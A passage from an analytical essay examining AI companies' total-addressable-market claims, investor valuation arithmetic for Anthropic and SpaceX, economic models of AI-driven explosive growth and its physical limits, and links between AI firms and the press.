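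Business applications at $22.7 trillion would be about fifteen times what companies outside China now spend on enterprise software. The figure makes sense only if it includes work that employees do today. It equals about 19 percent of the world economy, which Nolan puts at $120 trillion. The comparison is loose because GDP counts only the value each business adds, while revenue also covers what the business buys from others. But it gives an idea of how much existing activity would have to pass through AI companies' accounts.

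The lines also overlap, because companies that sell AI applications are among the main buyers of AI infrastructure. If SpaceX won every sale of applications, it would be supplying much of that computing power to itself, and it couldn't count the same work as revenue twice. The overlap is at most $2.4 trillion, so it matters less than the first line, but it means that one company couldn't collect the full total.

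SpaceX's AI business was very small by comparison. According to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought*, the unit that contains xAI and the social network X took in $818 million in the first quarter of 2026. At that pace, its annual revenue would be about one dollar for every $8,000 of the AI market that SpaceX claims. The whole company had a net loss of $4.9 billion on revenue of $18.7 billion in 2025, and satellite internet was its only profitable unit.

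SpaceX's best AI customer at the time of the filing was a competitor, Anthropic, which had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for computing power, more than four times what the AI unit was earning. By October the expected payments had risen to as much as $3.1 billion a month, according to Fried, though either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. At the full rate, Anthropic's yearly payments would be about twice SpaceX's total 2025 revenue. But these payments fall under infrastructure, which is about a tenth the size of business applications in the market estimate.

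### Anthropic's $30 trillion and its prospectus

In August 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic was likely to tell investors its potential market exceeded $30 trillion a year. The Journal's unnamed sources said the company reached the figure by considering all the work AI models could do. For comparison, the 191 technology companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of American shares, had combined revenue of $2.4 trillion the year before, according to The Next Web.

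Fred Hickey, who writes an investment newsletter, called the claim absurd because the entire US economy produces $32.5 trillion a year. His comparison makes the number look less plausible than it is, since Anthropic also sells abroad. Thirty trillion dollars is about half of the world's wages by Mechanize's count. Someone who expects AI to become able to do half of all paid work can get that number by taking half of total wages, but this makes the doubtful assumption that customers would pay an AI company the full wage.

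Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26. It deserves more weight than what unnamed people said about a planned pitch, because companies face legal liability for misleading investors in a prospectus. The filing shows that Anthropic is growing very fast, but its revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $46 billion at a yearly pace, is only 0.15 percent of the reported $30 trillion market. In *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”* (2026), Michael Parekh, who once worked at Goldman Sachs, adds that the company expects growth to slow, possibly significantly.

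According to one disclosure, half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, yet those customers spent less than 0.1 percent of their total expenses on Anthropic in the third quarter. Bajarin responded, "We are so early", and the share clearly has room to rise. For now, though, large companies seem to be buying AI on the scale of a software budget rather than a wage bill. The share would be many times higher if Anthropic were already replacing a noticeable part of their payrolls at close to the old wage.

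The valuation doesn't require Anthropic to win anything like the whole market. Jared Bernstein, who chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, and the economist Ryan Cummings worked out what it does require. Bernstein and Cummings (2026), in *The Fantastical Promises of a $2 Trillion IPO*, assume that:

- investors want 10 percent a year until 2031;
- the company then sells for 21.3 times its yearly profit, like other large technology firms;
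- it keeps 23.7 cents of each dollar of revenue after tax.

They conclude that Anthropic would need about $519 billion in yearly revenue by 2031 to support a $2 trillion valuation, which is $80 billion more than Google makes now. If anything, this estimate is too low. Five full years of 10 percent annual growth would raise the valuation from $2 trillion to $3.2 trillion, and the same method then gives a required revenue of about $640 billion. Both revenue estimates depend heavily on the assumed profit margin, which is higher than the typical large technology firm's pre-tax operating margin of 23.9 percent. With a lower margin, Anthropic would need more revenue.

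A large market figure is useful in a pitch mainly because it makes the required revenue look like a small share. Forecast revenue of $519 billion sounds modest as 1.7 percent of a $30 trillion market, but the same revenue is 35 percent of what businesses outside China spend on enterprise software, which sounds extraordinary for one company.

### What a seller earns when work becomes cheap

Suppose an AI company charges $10 for a job that used to cost $100 in wages. The customer saves $90, so a market estimate that counts the old wage is ten times too high, unless customers buy much more of the work at the lower price.

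Economists measure that response by the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 percent. If the elasticity stays the same at every price, a fall to one tenth of the old price multiplies the amount of work that people buy by 10 to the power of the elasticity:

revenue = $10 × 10^elasticity

The table applies this to the $100 job and then to the whole $30 trillion.

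| Elasticity | Work bought, compared with before | Revenue from the $100 job | What $30 trillion becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the same | $10 | $3 trillion |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | $32 | $9.5 trillion |
| 1 | 10 times | $100 | $30 trillion |
| 1.5 | 32 times | $316 | $95 trillion |

If the price of work falls by 90% and the elasticity of demand is 1, customers spend as much as before and get ten times the work. The elasticity probably differs a lot between kinds of work. A household needs one tax return a year however cheap tax returns become, so the elasticity for tax returns is probably close to 0. Many companies have long lists of software they would like but can't afford, so the elasticity for programming could well exceed 1. Adding up all the work AI could do at today's wages means assuming an elasticity of 1 for both.

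The AI company might also keep its price high. If it had no rivals, it could charge $90 for the $100 job, and with an elasticity of 0.5 it would collect about $95. Doctorow's account of the pitch, in which the AI company receives half of the dismissed worker's salary, assumes a price in between. A price near the old wage is hard to maintain once several companies can do the job, and Brunicki expects pressure from specialised models built on cheaper open-source systems. One early sign, cited by Marcus (2026) in *Anthropic’s $30 trillion fantasy*, is that Thomson Reuters built its own model on one from the Chinese company Alibaba to rely less on Claude. Thomson Reuters' technology chief compared using the leading laboratories' models to renting a house.

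This changes how demanding the Anthropic valuation is. If the price of work falls to a tenth and demand doesn't respond, the $30 trillion market shrinks to $3 trillion, and the $519 billion that Bernstein and Cummings calculate rises from 1.7 percent of the market to 17 percent. With an elasticity of 0.5, the share is 5.5 percent. Neither share is impossible for a market leader, but a prudent investor would view both very differently from 1.7 percent.

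The bottom row of the table can hold for the economy as a whole only if AI makes the world far richer. Demand for one kind of work can grow enormously because customers move money from other purchases. For half of all paid work, there isn't enough money elsewhere to move, since $95 trillion is nearly four fifths of everything the world now produces. Workers who lost their wages would also have less to spend. A market estimate of this size therefore implies very fast economic growth, whether or not the founder mentions it.

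The outcome in the top row would disappoint investors, but not necessarily anyone else. Customers would save $27 trillion a year while AI companies collected $3 trillion. The growth narrative could therefore be right that AI will transform the economy, even if AI companies are worth much less than their valuations imply.

### What investors do with the number

Brunicki told Nolan that professional investors would treat Anthropic's figure as a kind of mission statement. They build their own models of a company's cash flow from its contracts and planned products, usually covering about the next five years. He said small investors are more likely to take the figure at face value and find it inspiring.

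He is probably right about a company with Anthropic's accounts. His defence is harder to believe for young companies, which have little revenue to model. In the survey by Gompers and colleagues, almost a third of early-stage investors didn't forecast cash flows at all, so an estimate of the market may be the only number they have about the future. The defence also implies that the less able people are to judge the figure, the more they rely on it. That is close to what the harshest critics allege. Hickey accuses Wall Street and Silicon Valley of using such claims to take money from "unwitting" investors, and Marcus adds that pension funds will probably share the losses.

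Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University well known for valuing companies, objected to the SpaceX figure before that listing. He told the Journal that the AI portion was "reaching the end of what's plausible and pushing beyond". *The Anthropic IPO Arrives* (Damodaran, 2026) recounts his argument in October that investors would "price" Anthropic and OpenAI at their offerings rather than value them. Valuing a company means estimating the cash it will produce, while pricing it means looking at what people pay for similar companies relative to some simple measure, which for AI companies is annualised revenue. If he's right, the market figure influences the share price less than its critics suppose, because buyers are mostly watching recent sales and each other.

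Investors valued internet companies on similar measures in the 1990s. In October 1999, the 199 internet stocks that Mary Meeker of Morgan Stanley tracked were worth $450 billion, about 21 times their sales, and together they lost $6.2 billion. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in spring 2026, also about 20 times its annualised sales, but it then reported a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million. Brunicki thinks the strongest AI companies have sounder businesses than their dot-com predecessors, but that many start-ups now valued in the billions "are going to go to zero".

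The Next Web uses SpaceX's share price to judge what a market-size figure is worth. The shares sold at $135 in the June offering, rose, fell below $105 in early August and were back near $135 by the end of the month, so investors who bought at the offering had gained almost nothing, despite the company's claim to the largest market in history. This is weak evidence, because SpaceX published the figure before the offering and the $135 price already reflected any effect it had. To find out whether the figure raised the price, one would need to know what investors would have paid without it.

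### OpenAI's pitch and the definition of AGI

In May 2019, OpenAI had no market to measure, and Altman promised to ask the finished system how to earn investors a return. At the same event, he said the company could "maybe capture the light cone of all future value in the universe". A light cone is roughly everything that a signal travelling at the speed of light could ever reach, so a total addressable market of that size has no upper limit that would matter to an investor.

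Altman raised this as a reason to restrict what investors could earn. Two months earlier, OpenAI had capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, with anything above that going to its non-profit parent. Even with the cap, an investor who saw only a 2 percent chance of reaching it would double her money on average. She could therefore justify investing without believing Altman's forecast, as long as she gave it a small chance of being right.

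OpenAI's caps on investors' profits seem to explain the $100 billion profit test for AGI in its agreement with Microsoft. The Information reported in December 2024 that this was the maximum profit to which OpenAI's earliest investors were entitled. On that account, the figure was not an estimate of what AGI is worth. Microsoft also had reason to want a high threshold, because it would lose its rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI. In October 2025 the companies agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI.

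In 2019 AGI was supposed to produce the investors' return, and the later agreement defined AGI as a system that produced that return. Critics are right that finance shaped the definition, but it's less clear that it shaped what the researchers were trying to build, since a contract can define a term in a way that no researcher uses.

Belsunces Gonçalves calls promises of this kind "deep hype". Ordinary hype is about a product that is due soon, so it ends when the product disappoints people or fails to arrive. Deep hype lasts for many years because the promised thing is too distant and vague for anyone to check. This uncertainty helps founders and investors, because nobody can disprove the stories they tell about the future to make a technology that doesn't exist yet seem desirable and urgent.

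The description fits the light cone and the $30 trillion market well, but it fits other parts of the pitch badly. Anthropic reportedly projects revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028, a forecast anyone will be able to check within a few years. An AI company can offer investors a near-term forecast they can test along with a distant one they can't, and meeting the first makes the second more believable. But meeting the first may not be good evidence for the second, since a company could reach $200 billion in sales, less than 1 percent of $30 trillion, by selling tools to people who keep their jobs.

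David Kampmann's *Venture capital, the fetish of artificial intelligence, and the contradictions of making intangible assets* (2024) examines a venture-backed health start-up. Kampmann argues that investors treated AI as if it were valuable in itself. In his account, that belief obscured how hard it is to turn software and data into an asset that reliably earns money. A single company can't show how common this is, but the difficulty is easy to see in health care, because a medical product still needs clinicians, patients and someone to pay for it, however much health spending a founder cites in the pitch.

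### Whether stories raise money

The critics' argument assumes that a better story brings in more capital. Martens, Jennings and Jennings (2007) tested this in *Do the Stories They Tell Get Them the Money They Need?* They studied public offerings in three high-technology industries, combining a close reading of the companies' narratives with statistical tests of how well the companies raised money. The results supported their view that a story helps when it gives the company a clear identity, explains how it will exploit its opportunity and connects it to a wider conversation that investors already know. An AI company that presents itself as part of the next industrial revolution makes that connection almost automatically. However, the study can't fully separate the story's effect from the company's quality, because a sound plan is usually easier to explain.

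Name changes come closer to isolating the effect of the story, since a company can change its name without changing its business. In *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau (2001) studied 95 companies that took internet-style names between June 1998 and July 1999. Over the ten days around the announcement, the companies' shares gained about 74 percentage points more than expected from the market's movement. The extra gain was similar whether or not a company did much business on the internet, and the researchers saw no sign of it fading during the study period.

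A 2005 study by Cooper, Rau and other colleagues found that companies that dropped ".com" from their names after the crash also gained, by about 64 percent over the sixty days around the announcement. Investors seem to have rewarded whichever label was in fashion. These were mostly small companies in one of the most excitable markets in history, so the effect probably wouldn't be as large in a $65 billion private round, where investors can inspect the accounts, though a fashionable label might still raise the valuation.

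The evidence on AI labels is thinner. *The State of AI*, a 2019 report by the London venture firm MMC Ventures, reviewed 2,830 European start-ups that had been classed as AI companies. For about 40 percent of them, it found no evidence that AI was important to the product. It also found that companies with the AI label raised 15 to 50 percent more per funding round than other software companies. That gap doesn't measure the value of the label alone, because real AI companies may need more money for computing power and expensive staff. Many of the labels also came from outside databases rather than from founders.

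Some founders lie to investors. In April 2025, American prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with defrauding investors of more than $40 million. They allege that he told investors AI completed customers' purchases, when the automation rate was effectively zero and contractors in the Philippines did the work by hand. If the charges are accurate, investors funded the company without checking that its technology worked as described. Such cases show that a false story can raise money, but they are weak evidence about the largest laboratories, whose products millions of people use every day.

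Together, these studies make it likely that stories and labels affect how much money a company raises, at least when investors are excited and the facts are hard to check. None of them tests the claim that matters most here, that a company raises more with a story about transforming the whole economy than with a modest story about the same product. An experiment could test this fairly cheaply by sending investors the same business plan with different descriptions of its market.

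### How the money can make the promise partly true

A story that raises money for an AI company can also improve its product. When investors agree to a higher valuation, the company can raise the same sum by selling a smaller share of itself. In spring 2026, Anthropic sold about 6.7 percent of the company for $65 billion. At its valuation three months earlier, it would have had to sell almost 16 percent to raise that much. The company can spend the money on computing power, which lets it train more capable models and serve more customers. Better models bring in revenue, which supports a higher valuation in the next round.

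Anthropic's accounts show the later part of this loop. In the first quarter of 2025 the company spent $2.51 on computing and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue, according to Parekh. By the second quarter of 2026 it spent 48 cents, less than the 56 cents it had projected. Revenue had grown 1,368 percent in a year, while computing costs had grown 300 percent. An investor who believed the story early in 2025, when the company was spending more on computing and infrastructure than it earned, would have helped pay for the models that later made a profit.

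The early part of the loop is less straightforward, because most of Anthropic's capital arrived in the first half of 2026, after the business had taken off, and so can't have caused the take-off. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. So the models that made it successful had used only about $10 billion of investors' money, on top of what customers paid.

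The main effect of a high valuation so far may be on what suppliers are willing to promise. Bernstein and Cummings report that Anthropic has committed to pay $795 billion for computing power over ten years, and that it broadly can't cancel $516 billion of this. All the money it has raised would cover less than a fifth of the total. Suppliers have to believe in years of rapid growth to sign such contracts, and a company with a high valuation and a lot of cash is easier to believe. The company must then grow to pay for them. Tomasz Tunguz of Theory Ventures sees a simple case for a very high valuation and an equally simple case against it, which is that Anthropic has made these commitments but its customers have made no matching commitment to stay.

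Some of the money also circulates among the same companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all invest in Anthropic, supply its computing power and compete with it. Almost half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through their marketplaces. SpaceX could cite Anthropic's monthly payments when it promoted its own AI story to the public. Optimism about one company can therefore appear as revenue at another. The revenue is still real, since nearly 2,000 customers pay Anthropic $1 million or more a year, but a fall in one valuation could quickly damage several others.

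Anthropic hopes for a stronger version of the loop, in which models do the research that improves the next models. Mowshowitz reads this as the core of the business plan in the filing, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. If it works, the same capital would buy faster progress, and the investors' belief would have helped bring about the future they bet on. A promise that comes true this way was not simply hype in the everyday sense, even if nobody had good evidence for it when the founder made it.

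The loop improves what the models can do much more than it increases what customers will pay. OpenAI, Google and others are raising money and buying computing power for the same reasons, and Parekh expects OpenAI to consider Anthropic's newly published margins when it sets its prices. If several of these companies succeed at once, AI might do much of the work behind the $30 trillion estimate, but at a price much closer to $10 than to $100.

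## The claim that AI will make growth accelerate and continue without limit

Some of the best-known people in the AI industry forecast the very fast economic growth that a $30 trillion market implies, and a few describe growth that never has to stop.

Andreessen (2023) gives the fullest version of this claim in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, where he writes that "everything good is downstream of growth". He argues that of the three sources of growth, population, natural resources and technology, only technology is perpetual, because developed countries are losing population and natural resources have "sharp limits". He wants to put intelligence and energy in a feedback loop and "drive them both to infinity", and he thinks humanity could reach 50 billion people before it settles other planets. According to Fortune (2023), he has also estimated that AGI could lift American growth from about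 2 percent a year to 100 percent.

Decent evidence supports his premise about growth. Pritchett (2024), in *The Case for Economic Growth as the Path to Better Human Wellbeing*, finds that higher income per person is in practice both necessary and sufficient for high material wellbeing. Daniel Susskind, writing in the IMF's *We Must Change the Nature of Growth* (2024), points out that the share of people who can read has risen from one in ten in 1820 to nine in ten today, though he also blames growth for climate change and some inequality. But this evidence is mostly about escaping poverty, so it is of little use for judging what a rich country would gain from becoming a hundred times richer.

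In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman expects intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. With those and good governance, he writes, "we can theoretically have anything else". He imagines robots that run mines and factories to build more robots and data centres, and a world that might begin colonising space a year after it solves high-energy physics. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, published in the pro-growth newsletter Faster, Please!, still calls him "hardly a disinterested observer". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, also takes the technology seriously, but he expects things to go badly by default and thinks Altman is wrong to be reassuring.

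Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that if everything goes well, people will "travel to the stars and colonise the galaxy", starting in 2030, NDTV reported. A year later he told a Stanford audience that AGI could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, ten times faster, according to McDowell (2026). SpaceX's mission, as Lichtenberg quotes it from the company's prospectus, includes extending "the light of consciousness to the stars".

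### Level, rate and endlessness

These statements conflate three claims that need very different evidence. For example, a world economy of $120 trillion might grow by 3 percent a year.

- AI might raise the level of output. If it makes the economy 10 percent larger and growth then returns to 3 percent, the world is $12 trillion a year richer than it would have been, and the gap widens only as the economy grows.
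- AI might raise the growth rate. At 30 percent a year, the economy would double every 2.6 years instead of every 23. Economists who study this possibility usually call growth above 30 percent "explosive".
- Growth might never end. Even 1 percent a year would satisfy this claim if it lasted forever, so endless growth doesn't require acceleration. Nor does acceleration imply that growth is endless.

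A large one-time rise in output looks like a lasting increase in the growth rate while it is happening. If output rises tenfold in eight years, growth averages 33 percent a year over that period, even if it then stops. Hassabis's remark at Stanford describes the size and speed of a transformation but not what follows it. Altman makes a claim about the rate when he writes that technological progress "will keep accelerating". The clearest claim that growth is endless comes from Andreessen, who sees "no upper bound".

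### How AI could speed up growth

An economy can build more machines by investing, but it can't build more workers, so each new machine adds less because there are fewer people to use it. AI that could do any job would remove this obstacle. The economy could invest part of its output in both machines and AI workers, produce more, and invest more again.

Before they founded Mechanize, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, worked out how fast this loop could run, with support from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. Rearranging their condition for explosive growth gives a simple formula:

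growth rate = 0.3 × s × (150,000 ÷ c)^0.7

Here *s* is the share of output that the economy invests, *c* is the cost of an AI system that does one average worker's job, and 0.7 is labour's share of production. Using 2023 chip prices and a mid-range estimate of how much computation a human brain does, Erdil and Besiroglu put *c* at about $15,000. The table uses an *s* of 20 percent, which is typical for a Western country.

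| Cost of one AI worker | Yearly growth |
|---|---|
| $150,000 | 6% |
| $50,000 | 13% |
| $15,000 | 30% |
| $5,000 | 65% |

The model produces 30 percent growth without any new inventions, but this result is sensitive to cost. If the brain does ten times as much computation as the middle estimate, which is possible, the top row applies. Erdil and Besiroglu also leave out the cost of robots, though they mention that an industrial robot costs on the order of $100,000. If every AI worker needed one, growth would fall from 30 percent to about 7 percent. But many jobs don't need a robot, and both chips and robots are likely to get cheaper.

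The formula also leaves out wear. If all equipment lost 30 percent of its value each year, growth would be 30 percentage points lower, which would reduce it to zero in the $15,000 row. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that investing 40 percent of output, as some East Asian countries have done, would bring growth in that row back to 30 percent. Buildings and most machines last much longer than AI chips, so the actual loss would be between zero and 30 percent a year.

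New ideas make the loop stronger. Suppose the economy doubles all its machines and AI workers. With the same technology, output rises by a factor of 2^β, where β is 1 if output doubles too and less than 1 if something like land is scarce. Some of the new AI workers do research, which improves the technology. Ideas get harder to find, so doubling the research effort doesn't double productivity. Data on the American economy suggest that it multiplies productivity by only about 2^0.32. Together:

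increase in output = 2^(β + 0.32)

If β is above 0.68, output more than doubles each time the inputs double, so the economy can double its inputs again sooner. With β equal to 1, each doubling takes about 80 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes ten years, the second takes eight and the third 6.4, and infinitely many doublings would fit into about fifty years. Output can't become infinite, so the result means that growth would keep speeding up until something outside the model stopped it.

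The people who built these models make more cautious claims than those in the manifestos. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, Tom Davidson's 2021 report gave a tentative 30 percent chance of explosive growth this century if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. Erdil and Besiroglu themselves put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at "about even".

Newer work examines AI that improves AI. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), progress keeps accelerating only if models become cheaper to run as well as more capable. Cheaper models allow for more automated researchers, much as population growth allows for more human ones. If doubling the total research effort to date less than doubles the effective supply of automated researchers, each round of progress adds too few of them to sustain the pace, and growth slows. *The Economics of Recursive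 Self-Improvement* (2026) sets out what could lower this return on research effort over time, including shortages of human labour, data, and computing power for experiments.

### The tasks that AI can't do

All of this assumes that AI can replace people in nearly every task. The main objection is that it might not, and that the remaining tasks, which economists call weak links, would limit how fast the economy can grow. If AI designs a drug in a minute but patients have to take it for two years before anyone knows whether it works, faster design barely speeds up drug development.

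Erdil and Besiroglu have a formula for this case too. Suppose AI does an unlimited amount of some tasks almost for free, and the people who used to do them move to the tasks that are left. Then:

increase in output = (1 ÷ f)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

*f* is the share of tasks that still need people. σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is 0, more of one task doesn't help at all, and if σ is below 1, every task remains essential.

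| Tasks still needing people | Output if σ = 0 | Output if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 1.02 times | 1.04 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 25% | 4 times | 16 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 1% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

The top row might describe an economy in which AI has taken over only programming, and that economy is just 2 to 4 percent richer. Economists who expect modest gains and AI researchers who expect enormous ones could therefore agree on the formula and disagree only about how many tasks AI will take over, and when. The gains in the lower rows also require a huge supply of computing power. Erdil and Besiroglu note that if AI added only nine times the existing effort to each task, output could rise at most tenfold, even with full automation.

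The table also shows how much growth some objections still allow. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that human checking is the ultimate weak link, so even if AI does 99 percent of the work, the last 1 percent of human oversight prevents runaway growth. That may well rule out infinite output, but according to the bottom row, the economy could still become at least a hundred times larger before checking held it back. A hundredfold increase is growth of about 31 percent a year over 17 years, or under 5 percent a year over a century. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) argues for slow change, because physical tasks may stay too expensive to automate as long as computing power is limited.

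In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) make the most careful attempt to estimate when growth would accelerate. They calculate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87 percent of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Most of the benefit came from moving tasks from people to machines, which improve faster than people do. They used ChatGPT's research tool to find out when each task was automated, a measurement they call "heroic".

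They then use the model to project future growth. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes and income in the model becomes infinite around 2060. The paper is a draft and warns that its numbers may change. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) used figures from an earlier draft, in which an explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. The two dates may belong to different scenarios, but neither is certain enough to rely on heavily.

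Short-term estimates have risen too. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2024 paper by Daron Acemoglu, which estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices and got 0.7 points. After ten years, the economy would be less than 1 percent larger under Acemoglu's estimate and about 7 percent larger under theirs. Acemoglu's estimate came before AI agents that can work through long tasks on their own, so it now mainly shows what a prominent sceptic thought in 2024.

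Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) replies to work by Charles Jones in which growth reaches 13 percent by 2040 in the fastest scenario. The blogger expects at least 30 percent, mostly because he thinks automation will happen sooner. His view has some theoretical support. In a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues, described in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), runaway growth is possible even with bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough.

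Jones's *AI and Our Economic Future* calls an acceleration in growth "distinctly possible", even though American growth has stayed near 2 percent for 150 years. An earlier version, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026), adds that weak links might bring the dangers of AI sooner than the benefits, because an attacker only needs to break one link in the chain, while growth requires nearly all of them to improve.

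### Why growth has to end

Compound growth eventually exhausts any finite supply, and sooner than most people expect. Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On* considers an economy growing at 2 percent a year, which doubles about every 35 years. In 8,200 years it would double about 234 times, reaching about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. There are probably fewer than 10^70 atoms in the galaxy, and nobody could get far outside it in that time without travelling faster than light. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies the size of today's world economy.

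In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky says many readers objected that value could keep growing without more matter, because people might keep inventing better music, medicine and games with the same atoms. He accepts that several world economies per atom is imaginable, but he thinks it would take a more radical change than anything in history, and he wouldn't bet on it.

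Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy at the time, thinks an explosion of growth driven by AI is a serious possibility this century, alongside stagnation and collapse. He expects any such explosion to be short. If the economy doubled every year, it would hit the same limit within about 250 years, and if it doubled every month, within 20. *The future of growth*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, another group concerned with the far future, argues that growth rates will be near zero in the long run. So a person can believe in transformative AI, and even in explosive growth, while thinking that endless growth is impossible.

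Energy use would limit growth much sooner than atoms would. Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date* calculates that if energy use grew by 2 percent a year, the Earth's surface would be hot enough to boil water in a little over 400 years. Cleaner power doesn't help, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Andreessen wants to raise everyone to American levels of energy use and then multiply that by 1,000. At 2 percent a year, a thousandfold increase from today's average would take about 350 years, and his would start from the American level, which is much higher. His target would therefore bring the Earth's surface close to boiling, unless people used most of the energy away from Earth.

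Erdil and Besiroglu accept that limited resources must eventually stop growth, but ask whether they would do so soon enough to prevent explosive growth. They estimate that energy use could rise about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight reaching the Earth, and that people have built on only about 1.5 percent of the habitable land. That leaves room for an economy roughly a hundred times larger, even without more efficient use of resources. At 30 percent growth a year, the economy would reach that size in less than 18 years, so explosive growth appears physically possible but brief.

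### Becker's criticism

In his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*, Adam Becker, a science journalist trained in astrophysics, argues that superintelligence, space colonies and escape from death form an ideology of technological salvation. He thinks it appeals to billionaires because it lets them see the growth of their businesses as a moral mission and hope to escape every limit, including their own deaths. He also argues that the plans would fail, because Mars is a terrible place to live and exponential trends, such as the shrinking of transistors, always end.

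Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, ties the same vision more closely to finance. He argues that investors who back projects claiming to safeguard humanity's future can present themselves as its guardians, and extreme risk-taking then starts to look like a duty. He associates this with longtermism, the view that protecting future generations should be a central moral concern.

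Becker's physical arguments are strong against Andreessen's talk of infinity but much weaker against a forecast of 30 percent growth in the 2040s, because an economy can grow enormously before it runs out of sunlight. Some of the people he criticises, including Karnofsky, also accept that growth must end. Becker could fairly answer that a limit thousands of years away restrains nobody alive today, and that someone who hopes to fill the galaxy first still wants a great deal more of everything. But then the disagreement is mostly about this century, when weak links matter more than the number of atoms. His account of why billionaires like the story could be right whichever side is right about growth.

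### What investors need to be true

Investors mainly need AI to raise the level of output soon, and they need AI companies to keep enough of the gain. Growth in the distant future is worth little to them. With the required return and lasting growth rate that Rolfes used for Anthropic, payouts more than fifty years away make up about 1.5 percent of a company's value.

How large a rise in output they need depends on how much of the value the companies keep. Andreessen cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology capture only about 2 percent of its value. The revenue that Bernstein and Cummings think Anthropic needs by 2031 would bring in about $123 billion in yearly profit. If that were 2 percent of the value created, the total would be about $6 trillion a year, or 5 percent of the world economy. That is a very large effect for one company, but it is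 a one-time rise in output. The gain Aghion and Bunel estimate would be roughly enough if it held worldwide, while the gain Acemoglu estimates would be far too small. Several companies with similar valuations would need several times as much, unless they kept more than 2 percent.

There is good economic support for the claim that AI will raise the level of output, since even sceptics expect some gain and the dispute is over its size. A lasting rise in the growth rate is possible but depends on AI taking over nearly all tasks, including physical ones, at a low cost. Faster growth might also help shareholders less than it seems to. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have less reason to save, so they would probably demand a higher return before investing, which would lower share prices. Endless growth has almost no support. A model that produces infinite output has been pushed beyond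 the range where it is useful.

A company's mission in space can even cost its investors money. SpaceX doesn't plan to pay dividends in the foreseeable future, and the finance professor Jay Ritter warns in City AM's *SpaceX IPO prospectus is notably vague on Musk’s long-term ambitions* that its profits "may be squandered on sending people to Mars". A venture investor looking for a small chance of an enormous return might still like a story of unlimited growth. But fund arithmetic explains promises of huge profits by 2030 much better than promises to settle the galaxy.

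Hassabis's early experience supports the same conclusion. In 2010 he pitched DeepMind to British venture capitalists with a plan to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. They were "quite confused", he told the Stanford audience, and the company got by on a couple of million dollars.

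## How the story travels from investors to the press, research and government

By the time Hassabis told that story at Stanford, reporters were treating forecasts like his as news, and heads of government were repeating them. The critics' argument holds only if money helped this happen. Money, jobs and friendships connect AI companies and their investors to newspapers, universities, charities and ministries. It is much harder to show that these ties influenced anyone, because that requires showing that someone said or did something they otherwise wouldn't have.

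### Press and broadcasting

Founders can get their forecasts into newspapers without paying. The journalist only needs to quote a forecast accurately, and nobody can prove it wrong before the deadline. In 2018, researchers at Oxford's Reuters Institute examined 760 articles about AI from six British news outlets. Almost 60 percent were about companies' products, announcements or projects. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities, and 12 percent of the articles mentioned Elon Musk. Some imbalance is natural, since companies make the products. The study also predates the current boom, and it measured whose views reached readers, not what readers came to believe.

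AI companies and investors have since started buying media outlets. In April 2025, Andreessen Horowitz acquired Turpentine, a network of technology podcasts, and made its founder a partner. A year later, OpenAI bought TBPN, a daily online talk show that interviews founders and investors, and said the hosts would keep their editorial independence. Investors' arguments on such channels can reach readers abroad. David George argued on Andreessen Horowitz's own podcast that AI start-ups can turn money directly into better products, and a Chinese publication reported his argument.

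Ties to ordinary newsrooms are looser. Marc Benioff owns *Time* and runs Salesforce, a software company that has invested in Anthropic. In December 2025 *Time* named "the architects of AI" its person of the year. Editors with a different owner might well have made the same choice, because AI was arguably the biggest story of the year. OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to fund Axios newsrooms in four American cities, and it pays many publishers to use their articles. But when *The Atlantic* signed such a deal in 2024, it also published an article by one of its editors calling the arrangement a devil's bargain.

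An investor who owns a podcast influences its content. The cases involving independent newsrooms show contact, but they don't establish that it influenced coverage. A good test would check whether an outlet's AI coverage changed after it signed a deal in ways that coverage at similar outlets without deals did not.

### Research

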